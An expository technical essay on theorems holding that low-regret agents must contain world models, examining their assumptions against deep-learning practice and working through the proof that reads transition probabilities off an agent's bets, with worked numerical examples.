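# The assumptions behind proofs that capable agents must model their world, and what is left when training breaks them

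## What the theorems say and what they take for granted

A selection theorem is a proof that any system which performs well enough, by a stated measure, must have a certain internal structure or contain certain information. The name comes from processes that keep what performs well and discard the rest, such as natural selection or the training of a neural network. If no system can perform well without some feature, then training that ends in good performance must have produced that feature, even if nobody designed it in. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) uses the term for proofs of this kind about artificial agents, which are systems that choose actions to pursue goals.

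Whether a capable agent needs a model of its environment is an old dispute in artificial intelligence. The roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can arise from a tight loop of perception and action without an internal model. Several theorems now support the opposite view. If they hold for the systems that companies train, nobody can build a general agent without the hard work of learning how its environment behaves, and an engineer could in principle extract the model from a finished agent and use it to check the agent's plans. But real training departs from most of the theorems' assumptions.

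### A robot with two ways to succeed

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a maintenance robot faced with a broken machine. The robot succeeds if it either repairs the machine, which takes a fixed series of steps that must all work, or finds an engineer and raises the alarm.

The robot's choice is informative, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that it manages to fetch an engineer 60% of the time, and that each repair step works with probability 0.9. A four-step repair then succeeds with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, so repairing is the better option. A five-step repair succeeds with probability of about 0.59, so fetching the engineer is slightly better. A robot that always picks the better option will repair machines that need up to four steps and fetch an engineer for those that need more.

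Suppose an observer knows the 60% figure but not the 0.9, and sees only which way the robot sets off. From the switch between four steps and five, the observer can work out that a single step succeeds with a probability between about 0.88 and 0.90. The robot's behaviour therefore reveals the probability to within two or three percentage points, even though the robot never reported it and may have no component that anyone would call a model. The 2025 theorem generalises this method by using goals that set two results of the same action against each other, so the observer needs no probability in advance.

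### States, goals and regret

A state, s, is a full description of the situation at one moment: where the robot stands, what condition the machine is in, where the engineer is. An action, a, is something the robot can do next. The transition probability P(s'|s,a), such as the 0.9 above, is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s'. States, actions and transition probabilities make up a controlled Markov process. "Markov" means that the chances for the next step depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. The process has no reward function, because the goals come separately.

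A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action, given its history and its goal if it has one. A deterministic policy always gives the same action for the same history and goal. A stochastic policy gives each action a probability, and the agent samples an action from those probabilities.

In Richens and colleagues' setup, the simplest goal consists of a set of acceptable states, or state-action pairs, and a time condition, which can be now, at the next step, or eventually (at any later time, however distant). Sub-goals can follow one another in a fixed order, and the number in the sequence is the goal depth, n. Goals can also combine with "or", as repairing and fetching do in the robot's task. An agent can meet an either-or goal in two incompatible ways, so its first action shows which way it judges more likely to succeed.

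Regret, δ, is the share of the best achievable success probability that the agent loses on a goal. If fetching the engineer would work 60% of the time and the robot instead attempts a repair that works 50% of the time, it loses a sixth of the achievable probability, so δ is about 0.17. Zero is optimal and 1 is total failure. Because regret is measured against the best possible agent rather than certain success, an agent with a one in a thousand chance of success has no regret if no agent could do better. A limit on worst-case regret applies to every goal, while a limit on average regret applies only to the average over a stated set of goals. The average limit is much weaker, because an agent with an average regret of 1% can fail completely at one goal in a hundred.

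In the theorems, a world model is an approximation of all the transition probabilities with bounded error. This is narrower than ordinary usage. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, complains that the term is ambiguous and finds it used for video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict observations and actions together. Other researchers use it for the encoding of piece positions inside a network that plays a board game. That encoding represents the current state but does not by itself predict the result of any move.

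### Three results

The oldest of the three is the good regulator theorem. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered anything that acts to keep outcomes steady against disturbances, from an airport control tower to the part of a cow's brain that holds its blood temperature constant. They called a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how widely they scatter. They proved that the simplest optimal regulator follows a fixed mapping from events in the system to responses, so the same event always gets the same response. Conant and Ashby treated this mapping as a model and concluded that making a model is compulsory. Their proof supports a weaker claim than the one in their title, because a mapping can assign the same response to every event.

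Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, asked what an agent must know in order to cope when its environment changes. One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a new ward where the patients have all received some treatment, with its own cures and side effects, and who has to make good decisions there without a period of trial and error. They proved that an agent which keeps its regret low across a large enough set of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model, meaning one that covers what would happen if someone intervened on a variable as well as which variables tend to go together. With no regret the model is exact, and for small regret its error grows in proportion. (Regret in the 2024 paper is the expected utility that the agent loses, not a share of success probability.)

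The 2025 theorem keeps the environment fixed and varies the goals instead. Take an agent whose regret is at most δ on every goal up to depth n, where n is greater than 1. Write p for any one of the transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues proved that the agent's policy alone determines an estimate p̂ of it, with an error of at most

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition with even odds, an agent that loses at most 10% on goals of depth 101 determines the probability to within about 0.075. At depth 10,001, the margin falls to 0.0075. An agent that loses up to 90% can match the first guarantee, but only at a depth of about 900. So for any regret below 100%, enough depth makes the model arbitrarily accurate. However, the formula bounds absolute error, and for a rare transition even a small absolute error can be many times the probability itself. Agents with some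 regret or a limited depth may therefore know almost nothing about rare events.

### The assumptions

Richens and colleagues explicitly label only some of their assumptions. Those they label require the environment to be finite, communicating and stationary, and to offer at least two actions. Their definition of an agent adds full observation and a deterministic policy "for simplicity". The regret limit is the theorem's main condition. They also assume no deadlines, through their choice of goals, and no limit on computation, because they treat a policy as a mathematical function.

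The right-hand column below describes common practice, in which a neural network learns from reward or examples. It mentions two families of reinforcement learning algorithms: PPO, which adjusts a policy directly in small steps, and Dreamer, which trains a policy inside a learned model.

| Assumption | Meaning | What deep-learning training does instead |
|---|---|---|
| Finite states | The environment has a finite number of states. | Agents work from images, text or joint angles, where the possible situations are infinite in number or far too many to visit. |
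| Communicating | The agent can reach every state from every other state. | Simulators reset the environment between episodes. Outside them, a broken part or a deleted file can be permanent. |
| Stationary | The transition probabilities do not change over time. | Dynamics differ from one training environment to the next, and the world goes on changing after training ends. |
| Fully observed | The agent sees the exact state at every step. | The agent receives camera images, sensor readings or text, which leave part of the state hidden. |
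| At least two actions | The agent has a choice to make. | Training meets this condition. |
| Deterministic policy | The same history and goal always give the same action. | PPO, Dreamer and many other algorithms learn stochastic policies, as Nayebi notes. |
| A regret limit on every goal up to depth n | The agent loses at most a share δ of the best achievable success probability on each goal. | Training raises average reward over a sample of tasks, and a high average leaves room for total failure on some. |
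| Goals with no deadline | Success counts however late it comes. | Episodes end after a set number of steps, and many training objectives give less weight to late rewards. |
| No limit on computation | The policy may be any function from histories and goals to actions. | A network of limited size has limited time to compute each action. |

Better engineering practice would not remove the mismatch, because Zhu's definition of the general problem that a generalist agent has to solve includes partial observation, a stochastic policy, a finite number of steps and a reward averaged over environments and tasks. Some mismatches are easier to repair than others. Nobody can make a kitchen fully observable, but an operator can make a stochastic policy deterministic by always taking its most probable action. Doing so may change how well the agent performs.

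### What happens when an assumption fails

If all the theorem's assumptions hold, the policy determines the transition probabilities to within the stated error. If any assumption fails, the conclusion may still be true of a given agent, but the proof no longer establishes it. Probably the simplest example is a robot with an excellent model and a poor planner. It would fail at enough goals to exceed the regret limit but would still contain a world model.

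What can still be proved depends on which assumption fails, and there are three possible outcomes. In the mildest, the theorem still holds with a larger error bound, and the increase shrinks continuously to zero as the violation does. Nayebi replaces the limit on regret for every goal with a limit on average regret over a set of test goals, and also allows stochastic policies. The average error of the recovered model is then at most the sum of two terms, one that shrinks as the goals get deeper and one proportional to the average regret.

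The second outcome is collapse, where an agent can meet the weakened assumption while its behaviour puts no useful limit on the model. One policy that meets the weakened assumption in environments with very different transition probabilities is enough to prove a collapse. Richens and colleagues prove one this way for agents that care only about the next step. If all actions in an environment have the same effect, every policy is optimal for one-step goals whatever the transition probabilities are, so perfect performance on those goals reveals nothing about the probabilities.

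*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) lets the agent choose its actions at random and proves that an observer can still recover the transition probabilities, with somewhat larger errors, as long as regret stays below one half. At one half the method fails. The proof uses either-or goals in which the chances of the two branches add up to one, so an agent that picks a branch by tossing a coin succeeds half the time. No agent can do better than succeed every time, so the coin-tosser's regret is never more than one half. It therefore meets the limit on all these goals in any environment, and its choices reveal nothing about which environment it is in. The theorem itself may not fail at one half, because other kinds of goal might still reveal what the agent knows.

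In the third outcome, the proof recovers something weaker than the transition probabilities. Suppose the robot cannot see inside the machine, and a worn gear and a loose belt would produce exactly the same readings whatever the robot did. To succeed at goals about the readings, it has to predict them, but it does not have to tell the gear from the belt. In such settings, Nayebi recovers the predictive state, which is the set of probabilities of future observations under each possible course of action, given the history so far. The predictive state is real knowledge about the environment and may be all the agent needs, but it does not describe the hidden machinery.

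There is some evidence that the 2025 procedure works even where its proof does not apply. Richens and colleagues tested it in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, on agents that had learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. At the greatest depth tested, the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with an average error of 0.155 for the least experienced agents and 0.031 for the most experienced. The experiment is good evidence that the extraction works even when agents exceed the regret limit. However, these agents were built to plan with an explicit learned model, so the experiment does not show whether performing well would require an agent built without a model to learn one.

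## How the main proof reads transition probabilities off an agent's choices

The proof of the 2025 theorem replaces the robot's choice between repairing a machine and fetching an engineer with, in effect, a bet on how often one transition will occur in a series of trials. Richens and colleagues adjust the terms until the agent switches its bet, and the point where it switches gives the transition probability.

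The procedure deals with one transition at a time. Suppose a machine has jammed (state s). When a robot presses the reset button (action a), the machine starts running (state s') with probability p. An observer who wants to know p can set the robot goals and watch which action it takes first, but cannot test the machine or look inside the robot.

### The either-or goal

The observer gives the robot a goal with two branches:

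- press reset now, and then, in 20 presses on the jammed machine, see it start at most k times; or
- sound the horn now, and then, in 20 presses on the jammed machine, see it start more than k times.

In both branches, every trial consists of taking action a in state s. Sounding the horn is action b, but any action other than a would do, because the opening action doesn't affect the trials and only commits the robot to a branch. A robot that has sounded the horn cannot satisfy the branch that opens with a press, however the trials turn out.

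Let m be the number of trials. (Richens and colleagues use n for both the number of trials and the goal depth, which makes their formulas easy to misread.) Each trial has two sub-goals. First, the robot must be at the jammed machine and press the button. Then, at the next step, the machine must be running or not running, as the goal requires. The opening action adds one to the depth, so n = 2m + 1, and 20 trials give a depth of 41.

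Before the observer can interpret the choice, there has to be a formula for how well the best possible agent would do on each branch. Richens and colleagues find it by first making the task easier. They add an imaginary action that takes the agent straight back to s from anywhere. An extra option cannot lower the best achievable chance of success, so the best result with the imaginary action is an upper limit on the best result without it. And with that action available, the agent has nothing left to decide after its opening move except to keep returning and pressing. Each press works with probability p, independently of the others. The number of successes, X, therefore follows the binomial distribution, the same one that describes the number of heads in m tosses of a biased coin:

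P(X = r) = [m! / (r!(m − r)!)] × p^r × (1 − p)^(m − r).

The powers of p and 1 − p give the probability of one particular order of r successes and m − r failures, and the fraction is the number of possible orders.

The real agent can do just as well without the imaginary action. In a finite communicating environment, every state has a route to s whose steps each have some chance of working. If a step fails, the agent starts again from wherever it has landed. It can try as often as it likes, so it gets back to s with probability 1. The proof therefore requires the robot to be able to jam the machine again after every success, though a maintenance robot would not normally need to do this.

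The best chance of success is therefore P(X ≤ k) for the branch that opens with a, and P(X > k) for the branch that opens with b. These two tails of the distribution add up to 1, and neither depends on any transition probability except p, however complicated the rest of the environment is. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) use this property as a definition in *World Models in Pieces*, where a goal is specific to a transition if the best achievable chance of success depends on that transition's probability and no other.

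More trials let the observer compare p with finer fractions. With a single trial and k = 0, the two branches succeed with probabilities 1 − p and p, so the agent's choice shows only whether p is above or below one half. According to the paper's theorem on short-sighted agents, goals that concern only the next step do not reveal even that much.

### Where the agent changes sides

As k rises, "at most k" becomes easier to achieve and "more than k" becomes harder. When k reaches m, the branch that opens with b is impossible, and an agent with any regret limit below 1 has to open with a. So there is a smallest value of k at which the agent opens with a, called k*.

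Suppose p is 0.3 and there are 20 trials. The table gives the chances around the middle of the range. The last column shows how much of the best achievable success probability an agent would lose by starting with the wrong action.

| k | At most k successes (open with a) | More than k successes (open with b) | Better opening | Loss from the other opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.107 | 0.893 | b | 88% |
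| 4 | 0.238 | 0.762 | b | 69% |
| 5 | 0.416 | 0.584 | b | 29% |
| 6 | 0.608 | 0.392 | a | 36% |
| 7 | 0.772 | 0.228 | a | 71% |
| 8 | 0.887 | 0.113 | a | 87% |

An optimal agent opens with b when k is 5 or less and with a when k is 6 or more, so k* is 6. This is the median of the distribution, the value with at least half the probability at or below it and at least half at or above it. The median of a binomial distribution lies within 1 of its mean, mp, so k*/m is within 1/m of p. Here k*/m is 6/20, which happens to equal p exactly.

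Algorithm 1, which Richens and colleagues print with their proof, returns a slightly different estimate, (k* − ½)/m. Subtracting ½ puts the estimate midway between the last k at which the agent opened with b and the first at which it opened with a. For the robot this gives 5.5/20 = 0.275, an error of 0.025. An optimal agent would switch at 6 for any p between about 0.28 and 0.33, so the subtraction moves the estimate just outside the range that fits the agent's behaviour. The effect is small and disappears as m grows.

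The observer only needs to see the robot's first action each time, so the robot never has to carry out the 20 presses. Richens and colleagues suggest a binary search instead of trying every k. The search starts in the middle of the range and halves it after each answer, so five questions are enough for 20 trials. To recover a whole model, the observer repeats the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 such combinations.

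### What an imperfect agent reveals

An agent with some regret may choose the worse branch, but only when the two branches are close enough. Suppose that it opens with a. Its chance of success is then at most P(X ≤ k). The regret limit says that its chance is also at least 1 − δ times that of the best branch, and so at least (1 − δ)P(X > k). Putting the two together, and doing the same for b:

- if the agent opens with a, then P(X ≤ k) ≥ (1 − δ) P(X > k);
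- if the agent opens with b, then P(X > k) ≥ (1 − δ) P(X ≤ k).

The agent opens with a at k* and, since k* is the smallest such value, with b at k* − 1. "More than k* − 1" means the same as "at least k*". Each of these inequalities compares a tail with whatever is left of the total probability of 1, so a line of algebra turns them into

P(X ≤ k*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) and P(X ≥ k*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ).

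If the agent opens with action a even at k = 0, then k* is 0 and the condition on P(X ≥ k*) holds automatically. With no regret, the right-hand side is one half and the conditions define the median. As δ rises, the right-hand side falls and k* can be further from the median. At δ = 1, the right-hand side is zero, so the agent can switch anywhere.

The threshold is one third for a regret limit of 0.5. For the robot, P(X ≤ 4) is only 0.238, so k* cannot be 4 or less. P(X ≥ 7) is 0.392, which meets the threshold, but P(X ≥ 8) is only 0.228, so k* cannot be 8 or more. The switch may therefore be at 5, 6 or 7, and Algorithm 1 returns 0.225, 0.275 or 0.325 respectively. In the table, the wrong opening loses less than half of the achievable success at k = 5 and k = 6, so the agent can choose either opening there. At every other k, the wrong opening would break the regret limit.

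Even if an agent loses up to half of what it could achieve, its estimate is at most one trial away from the optimal agent's. An agent that never loses more than 28% has to make exactly the same choices as an optimal one on all of these goals, because even the least harmful mistake would lose 29%. A bad choice loses little only near the median, so a limit on losses confines mistakes to a narrow band around it.

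An agent that ignored the question would have high regret on some goals. If the robot always opened with a, at k = 0 it would be betting on 20 failures in a row. The probability of that is 0.0008, while the alternative is almost certain, so the robot's regret on that goal would exceed 99.9%.

### The error bound

The one-sided Chebyshev inequality limits how far k* can be from the mean, mp, if both tails must reach the threshold. For any distribution, the chance that a random quantity exceeds its mean by t standard deviations or more is at most 1/(1 + t²). The standard deviation of X is √(mp(1 − p)).

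Suppose that k* lies above the mean, by t standard deviations. The inequality says that P(X ≥ k*) is at most 1/(1 + t²), while the agent's behaviour says that it is at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). Both can be true only if

1 + t² ≤ (2 − δ)/(1 − δ) = 1 + 1/(1 − δ),

which means that t² is at most 1/(1 − δ). If k* lies below the mean, the same argument applies to the lower tail. In both cases k* is within √(mp(1 − p)/(1 − δ)) of mp. Dividing by m turns this into a limit on the error of the estimate p̂ = k*/m:

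|p̂ − p| ≤ √( p(1 − p) / (m(1 − δ)) ).

m trials need a depth of n = 2m + 1, so m = (n − 1)/2. Substituting this gives the bound as the theorem states it, √(2p(1 − p)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For the robot with a regret limit of 0.5, the bound is √(0.21/10), or about 0.145. The real error of k*/m in this example is never more than 0.05, so the guarantee is loose by a factor of about three. With no regret it is 0.102. The looseness comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which has to cover distributions much less well behaved than the binomial. (The bound applies to k*/m. For Algorithm 1's estimate one should add half a trial, 1/(2m), which is 0.025 here.)

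For small regret and many trials, Richens and colleagues approximate the binomial with a bell curve and get a tighter error bound, with one term that shrinks like δ/√n and another that shrinks like 1/n. Regret matters little here because it hardly moves the threshold. An agent with a regret limit of 10% needs a tail probability of at least 0.474 instead of 0.5, which shifts the permitted range in the 20-trial example by much less than one trial.

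The general bound is zero when p is 0 or 1 because an agent with any regret limit below 1 can never bet on something impossible. If the reset button never works, the robot's first action is *a* even at k = 0, so k* is 0 and the estimate is exactly right. Algorithm 1 as printed starts its search at k = 1, so it would return 0.025 for this button instead of 0.

An estimate of zero does not mean that a transition is impossible. With 20 trials, an optimal agent switches at k* = 0 for every p up to about 0.034, because at that rate it is still more likely than not that no trial succeeds. If a press set fire to the machine one time in 50, the estimate k*/m would still be zero. Detecting a transition with that probability takes at least about 35 trials.

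### Other bets that work

Nothing in the argument requires this particular pair of branches. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) reuses the construction almost unchanged, but Lu and colleagues alter the bet and get a different kind of guarantee. In their version, the branch that opens with a requires exactly r successes, and the one that opens with b requires exactly r + 1. The ratio of the two probabilities is simple:

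P(X = r + 1) / P(X = r) = [(m − r)/(r + 1)] × [p/(1 − p)].

It equals 1 when p is (r + 1)/(m + 1). These values of p, one for each r, divide the range from 0 to 1 into m + 1 equal intervals, and an optimal agent's choices show which interval contains p. If the agent first opens with a at r*, the estimate is the middle of that interval, (r* + ½)/(m + 1), so the error is at most 1/(2(m + 1)). For the robot, r* is 6, the estimate is 0.310 and the maximum error is 0.024, about a quarter of the Chebyshev bound for an optimal agent.

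With regret below one half, the bound that Lu and colleagues prove is

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1/(2(m + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p)/(1 − 2δ).

At a regret limit of 10% and 20 trials, this bound is 0.056 for the robot, compared with 0.108 from the original theorem. But the second term does not contain m, so it stays at 0.026 however many trials the goal includes. From about 290 trials onwards, the original bound is tighter.

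The error does have a floor when the agent bets on exact counts. With a thousand trials and p equal to 0.3, exactly 300 successes and exactly 301 are almost equally likely, so choosing the wrong one barely lowers the agent's chance of success. The same is true of other adjacent counts nearby. An agent allowed 10% regret could act on these goals as though p were anything from 0.28 to 0.32. The original bet on tails does not have this problem. The chance of at most 280 successes is less than one in ten, so an agent that opened with a there would have far more than 10% regret. In both versions the error disappears if regret goes to zero and depth grows without limit, but only the original bet lets greater depth make up for a fixed amount of regret.

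Both bets take few words to describe in English, but they are very long in the formal language of goals, where each branch lists every order of successes and failures that would satisfy it. For 20 trials, the two branches of the original bet list 2²⁰ orders between them, more than a million. Richens and colleagues therefore also give a simplified procedure, which they used in their experiment, with only one sequence in each branch. The observer first offers the agent a choice between betting on one success and betting on one failure. The robot, with p = 0.3, bets on failure. The observer then offers 20 failures in a row against k successes in a row and raises k until the robot prefers the failures. Twenty failures have a probability of 0.7²⁰, or 0.0008, while five successes have a probability of 0.0024 and six have 0.0007, so the robot switches to the failures at k = 6. Using the midpoint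 between five and six, the observer solves p^5.5 = (1 − p)^20 and gets an estimate of 0.289.

Richens and colleagues say this procedure has weaker error bounds. Cifuentes has since proved that two-sequence goals of this kind allow an error that shrinks roughly as (log n)/n, both for optimal deterministic agents and for those with regret below one half. This is faster than the general bound's 1/√n, and the agent has to succeed at far fewer goals.

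Near-optimal success is much harder to check in the bet on unbroken runs than in the bet on tails, though the formula doesn't show this. In the bet on tails, one branch always has at least an even chance, so a tester could run the agent a few hundred times and see whether its success was close to the best possible. In the bet on unbroken runs, even an optimal robot fails more than 99.7% of the time at the values of k where it changes sides. Regret is a share of the best achievable success, so a drop from 0.24% to 0.08% counts as a loss of two thirds. Detecting such a loss would take thousands of attempts, and a training process that rewards success would hardly respond to it.

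### Where each assumption enters

The calculation of the two tails relies on finite states, communication, stationarity and the absence of deadlines. If one of these assumptions fails, the binomial formula may be wrong, in which case the observer would be using the wrong probabilities to interpret the agent's choice. The separate assumptions about the agent make its opening action a reliable sign of which tail is larger.

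Full observation matters for both. The agent in the proof uses its view of the current state to steer back to s. Because it also sees the starting state exactly, its first action can depend only on that state and the goal. With a noisy sensor, even a deterministic agent might take different first actions on two occasions that differed only in the sensor's reading.

| Assumption | Step of the proof that uses it | What could go wrong without it |
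|---|---|---|
| Finite and communicating | The agent can always return to s for the next trial. | The agent gets stuck after a few trials, and its chance of success depends on other transitions as well as p. |
| No deadline | The agent can keep trying until it gets back, so its return is certain. | Time runs out on the way back, and the best branch depends on speed as well as p. |
| Stationary | All the trials share one p, so the number of successes is binomial. | There is no single p to estimate, and the agent may gain by waiting for a good moment. |
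| At least two actions | The two branches open with different actions. | The opening action cannot show which branch the agent has chosen. |
| Fully observed | The starting state and the goal fix the opening action, and the agent can see its way back to s. | The opening action varies with what the agent happens to perceive. |
| Deterministic policy | One question produces one clear choice. | The observer has to estimate how often the agent opens each way, and an even split reveals nothing. |
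| Regret limit | Choosing the worse branch is too costly unless the two tails are close, so the switch must come near the median. | The agent can open with a every time, whatever p is. |
| No limit on computation | The agent has an answer for every k, however many trials the goal includes. | The agent copes with short series and fails on long ones, so the error stops shrinking. |

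## Near-optimal success on every task

The theorem's regret limit is stricter than it may look. An agent can lose 90% of the achievable success on every goal, and the error in the recovered model still goes to zero as the goals get deeper. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an overview for mathematicians, accurately describes the result as holding "even for agents that usually fail", but this description is easy to misread. The agent must still keep a tenth of the best achievable success on every goal, however deep, and an agent with any lasting error about a transition probability cannot do that.

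### A small error on a long bet

Suppose the reset button starts the jammed machine with probability 0.3, but the robot acts as if the probability were 0.35. The observer has it bet on whether 1,000 presses will produce more than 325 starts or at most 325. If the probability were 0.35, there would be about 350 starts and a 95% chance of more than 325, so the robot bets on more than 325. The real chance is about 4%, because the machine will start about 300 times, give or take 15. Betting on at most 325 would have succeeded 96% of the time. The robot's regret is therefore 1 − 0.04/0.96, or about 0.96.

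Some of its other bets are worse. For example, the robot bets that there will be more than 349 starts, which has a chance of less than one in 2,000, so its regret there is above 99.9%. With 20 presses, the same wrong figure causes only one mistake, at k = 6, with a regret of 36%. With 100 presses, the worst regret is 81%.

The share of successes in a long series settles ever more closely around the true probability, while the robot's figure stays 0.05 away from it. Rearranging the theorem's own bound shows how quickly this hurts. If the point where an agent switches puts the estimate at a distance ε from p, its regret on at least one of the bets is no less than

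1 − p(1 − p)/(mε²).

This is 0.92 for an error of 0.05 and 1,000 trials, and for any nonzero error it approaches 1 as m grows. Therefore, only agents that are exactly right can meet a regret limit that holds at every depth.

Training on a finite amount of data produces errors of about this size. A robot that estimated the probability from 84 presses would typically be off by √(0.21/84), or 0.05. In general, an estimate from N presses has a typical error of √(p(1 − p)/N), and the share of successes in a bet on m presses typically varies by √(p(1 − p)/m). When m equals N, the two are the same size, and an error that large is enough to push the worst regret to about 80%. So an agent can be relied on to keep its regret well below 80% only in bets that involve fewer tries at the transition than it had in training, and for bets ten times as long it needs ten times the data.

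The limit in which depth grows and the error vanishes therefore doesn't apply to any single agent that learned a random transition from finite data. For such an agent, the guarantee improves with depth only up to a point set by its data, beyond which it no longer holds. The weaker conclusion that still makes sense is that the agent's behaviour determines p about as precisely as its experience did.

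Deterministic environments are an exception. If an action in a given state always has the same result, an agent can learn that result from a single observation. An agent that has learned the rules of chess, for example, has no sampling error that could hurt its performance.

Lu and colleagues argue for a similar conclusion by taking a goal on which the agent has some regret and requiring the agent to achieve it many times, returning to the start each time. An agent that falls 5% short of the best achievable success rate on the single goal reaches only 0.95⁴⁵, or about 10%, of the best achievable rate over 45 repetitions. Their proof assumes that the agent acts in each repetition as it would if given the goal alone, but a policy that takes the goal as an input could act differently when the goal changes. The argument from long bets similarly assumes that the robot uses 0.35 whatever the length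 of the bet. Both arguments could fail for a system that had memorised a separate answer for every goal, but no training run could cover more than a tiny part of the goals.

Experiments by Lu and colleagues show how fast the assumption fails in practice. They gave agents a model learned from 4,000 random steps, then checked for each sampled transition whether the agent's bets on exact counts stayed within a given regret limit. With a limit of 1%, 26.0% of the transitions passed at 25 trials and only 3.2% at 400. With a limit of 15%, the pass rate fell from 53.5% to 35.0% and levelled off. It could level off because, for bets on exact counts, a fixed regret limit allows a fixed error. This isn't true of bets on tails, so their pass rate should keep falling.

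### Recovery from agents that break the limit

Richens and colleagues designed their experiment to test agents that do very well on some goals and very badly on others. Their random environment had 20 states and 5 actions, and an action could lead to at most five different next states. They trained 10 agents on each of 11 amounts of random experience, then ran the simplified procedure, with its bets on unbroken runs, at depths from 10 to 600.

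The agents' complete failures occurred at every depth and with every amount of training. (An agent whose model lacks a route back to the target state might circle forever and fail every goal that needs it.) These are some of the average errors that Richens and colleagues report for the recovered probabilities:

| Training steps | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 100 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
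| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 4,000 | 0.088 | 0.054 | 0.051 | 0.049 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals reduce the error at first, because they let the observer ask finer questions. Beyond a depth of about 100 they hardly help, and the error settles at a level that depends on the amount of training. Each doubling of the training steps divides that level by between 1.4 and 1.5, close to the factor of √2 by which sampling error shrinks when the number of samples doubles.

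The size of the error fits too. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times. An estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries is off by about 0.03 on average, which matches the procedure's error. With 500 steps there are about five tries, and the same calculation gives 0.13. The measured error was somewhat higher, at 0.155, perhaps because a random walk doesn't visit all states equally often.

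So the procedure seems to have recovered what the agents had learned, including their mistakes. A variant of the theorem explains why this is possible: Richens and colleagues show that the proof still works if regret is measured inside the agent's own model instead of the real environment, and that the procedure then returns the agent's model. These agents planned well with the models they had, so they could come close to meeting this version of the assumption while badly violating the original. However, the variant assumes from the start that the agent has a model.

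That assumption was certainly true here, because each agent chose its opening action by comparing the chances of the two runs in its explicit model. The procedure recovered the numbers without access to the model, but the result does not extend to agents trained without an explicit model.

Richens and colleagues also report that the error falls as the inverse square root of depth, as in the theorem. Depth here means the greatest depth at which an agent keeps its average regret to 4%, so the trend is across agents with different amounts of training. It does not mean that a given agent's error keeps falling as an observer asks it about deeper goals.

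### Average regret

Training usually raises an average over many tasks, so a theorem that assumes low average regret is closer to what training can deliver. The robot that mistakes 0.3 for 0.35 shows how much average regret can differ from worst-case regret. The averages below cover all the bets about this one transition, from k = 0 to k = m.

| Presses in the bet | Bets the robot gets wrong | Worst regret | Average regret |
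|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 of 21 | 0.36 | 0.017 |
| 100 | 5 of 101 | 0.81 | 0.027 |
| 200 | 10 of 201 | 0.92 | 0.032 |
| 1,000 | 50 of 1,001 | above 0.999 | 0.041 |

At 1,000 presses the robot is about as bad as possible by one measure and loses only 4% by the other.

Nayebi keeps the bet on tails but changes how the observer reads the answers. A single switching point is no longer reliable, because an agent with low average regret can still be badly wrong on a few bets. The observer therefore sums the agent's probability of opening with b across all values of k. An optimal agent opens with b exactly when k is below the median, so its sum is the median. One such mistake changes the sum by at most 1, and so changes the estimate of p by at most 1/m.

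The proof then limits how often an agent with low regret can open the wrong way. Call the distance between a branch's chance of success and one half the margin of the bet. If the agent opens the wrong way with probability w, its regret on a bet with margin g is at least

w × 4g/(1 + 2g).

When the chances are 75% and 25%, the margin is 0.25 and the multiplier is 2/3. An agent that always opens the wrong way loses two thirds of the achievable success, and one that opens the wrong way 30% of the time loses a fifth.

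For bets that are nearly even, the multiplier is close to zero and regret barely restrains the agent. Nayebi therefore picks a cut-off γ between 0 and ½ and assumes the worst about every bet with a smaller margin. There are few of these, because only values of k near the median give close bets. Their number grows like √m, so their share of all the bets shrinks like 1/√m. On the remaining bets, the probability of a wrong opening is at most the regret divided by c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ). Writing δ̄ for the average regret over all transitions and all values of k, the average error of the recovered model is at most

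t/√m + δ̄/c + a term of order 1/m, where t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)).

With an average regret of 4%, 1,000 trials and a cut-off of ¼, the first term is 0.055, the second is 0.060 and the last, using the constants in the proof, is about 0.004. The average error is therefore guaranteed to be at most about 0.12. With unlimited depth, the first and last terms vanish, leaving 0.060. Moving the cut-off closer to ½ reduces this remaining term towards 0.04, the average regret, but makes t larger, so it lowers the overall bound only when goals are very deep.

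No better proof could remove the remainder. The robot bets wrongly at every k between 0.3m and 0.35m, which is 5% of its bets at any depth, and its regret on nearly all of those bets approaches 1 as m grows. Its average regret therefore approaches 0.05, the size of its error. An agent that misjudged every transition by 0.05 could keep an average regret of 5% however large m became, so an average regret of 5% cannot guarantee an average error below 0.05. Greater depth exposes a fixed error under a worst-case limit on regret, but under an average limit the regret caused by that error only settles at a fixed level.

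The theorem's guarantee on average error therefore weakens gradually if regret is limited on average rather than on every task. Apart from terms that vanish as depth increases, the bound on that error is proportional to the regret, so it falls to zero as the regret does.

But in a large environment, average error can be low even when an agent has learned nothing. Imagine 1,000 states and an agent that opens with *a* whatever the bet, as if no transition ever happened. The probabilities of the 1,000 possible next states add up to 1, so their average is 0.001, and a model that sets them all to zero has an average error of 0.001. The agent's average regret is also about 0.001, because most combinations of state, action and next state are impossible transitions, for which opening with *a* is right. Nayebi's bound holds for this agent even though it has learned nothing. The guarantee means little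 unless the average regret is well below one divided by the number of states, or the average leaves out impossible transitions.

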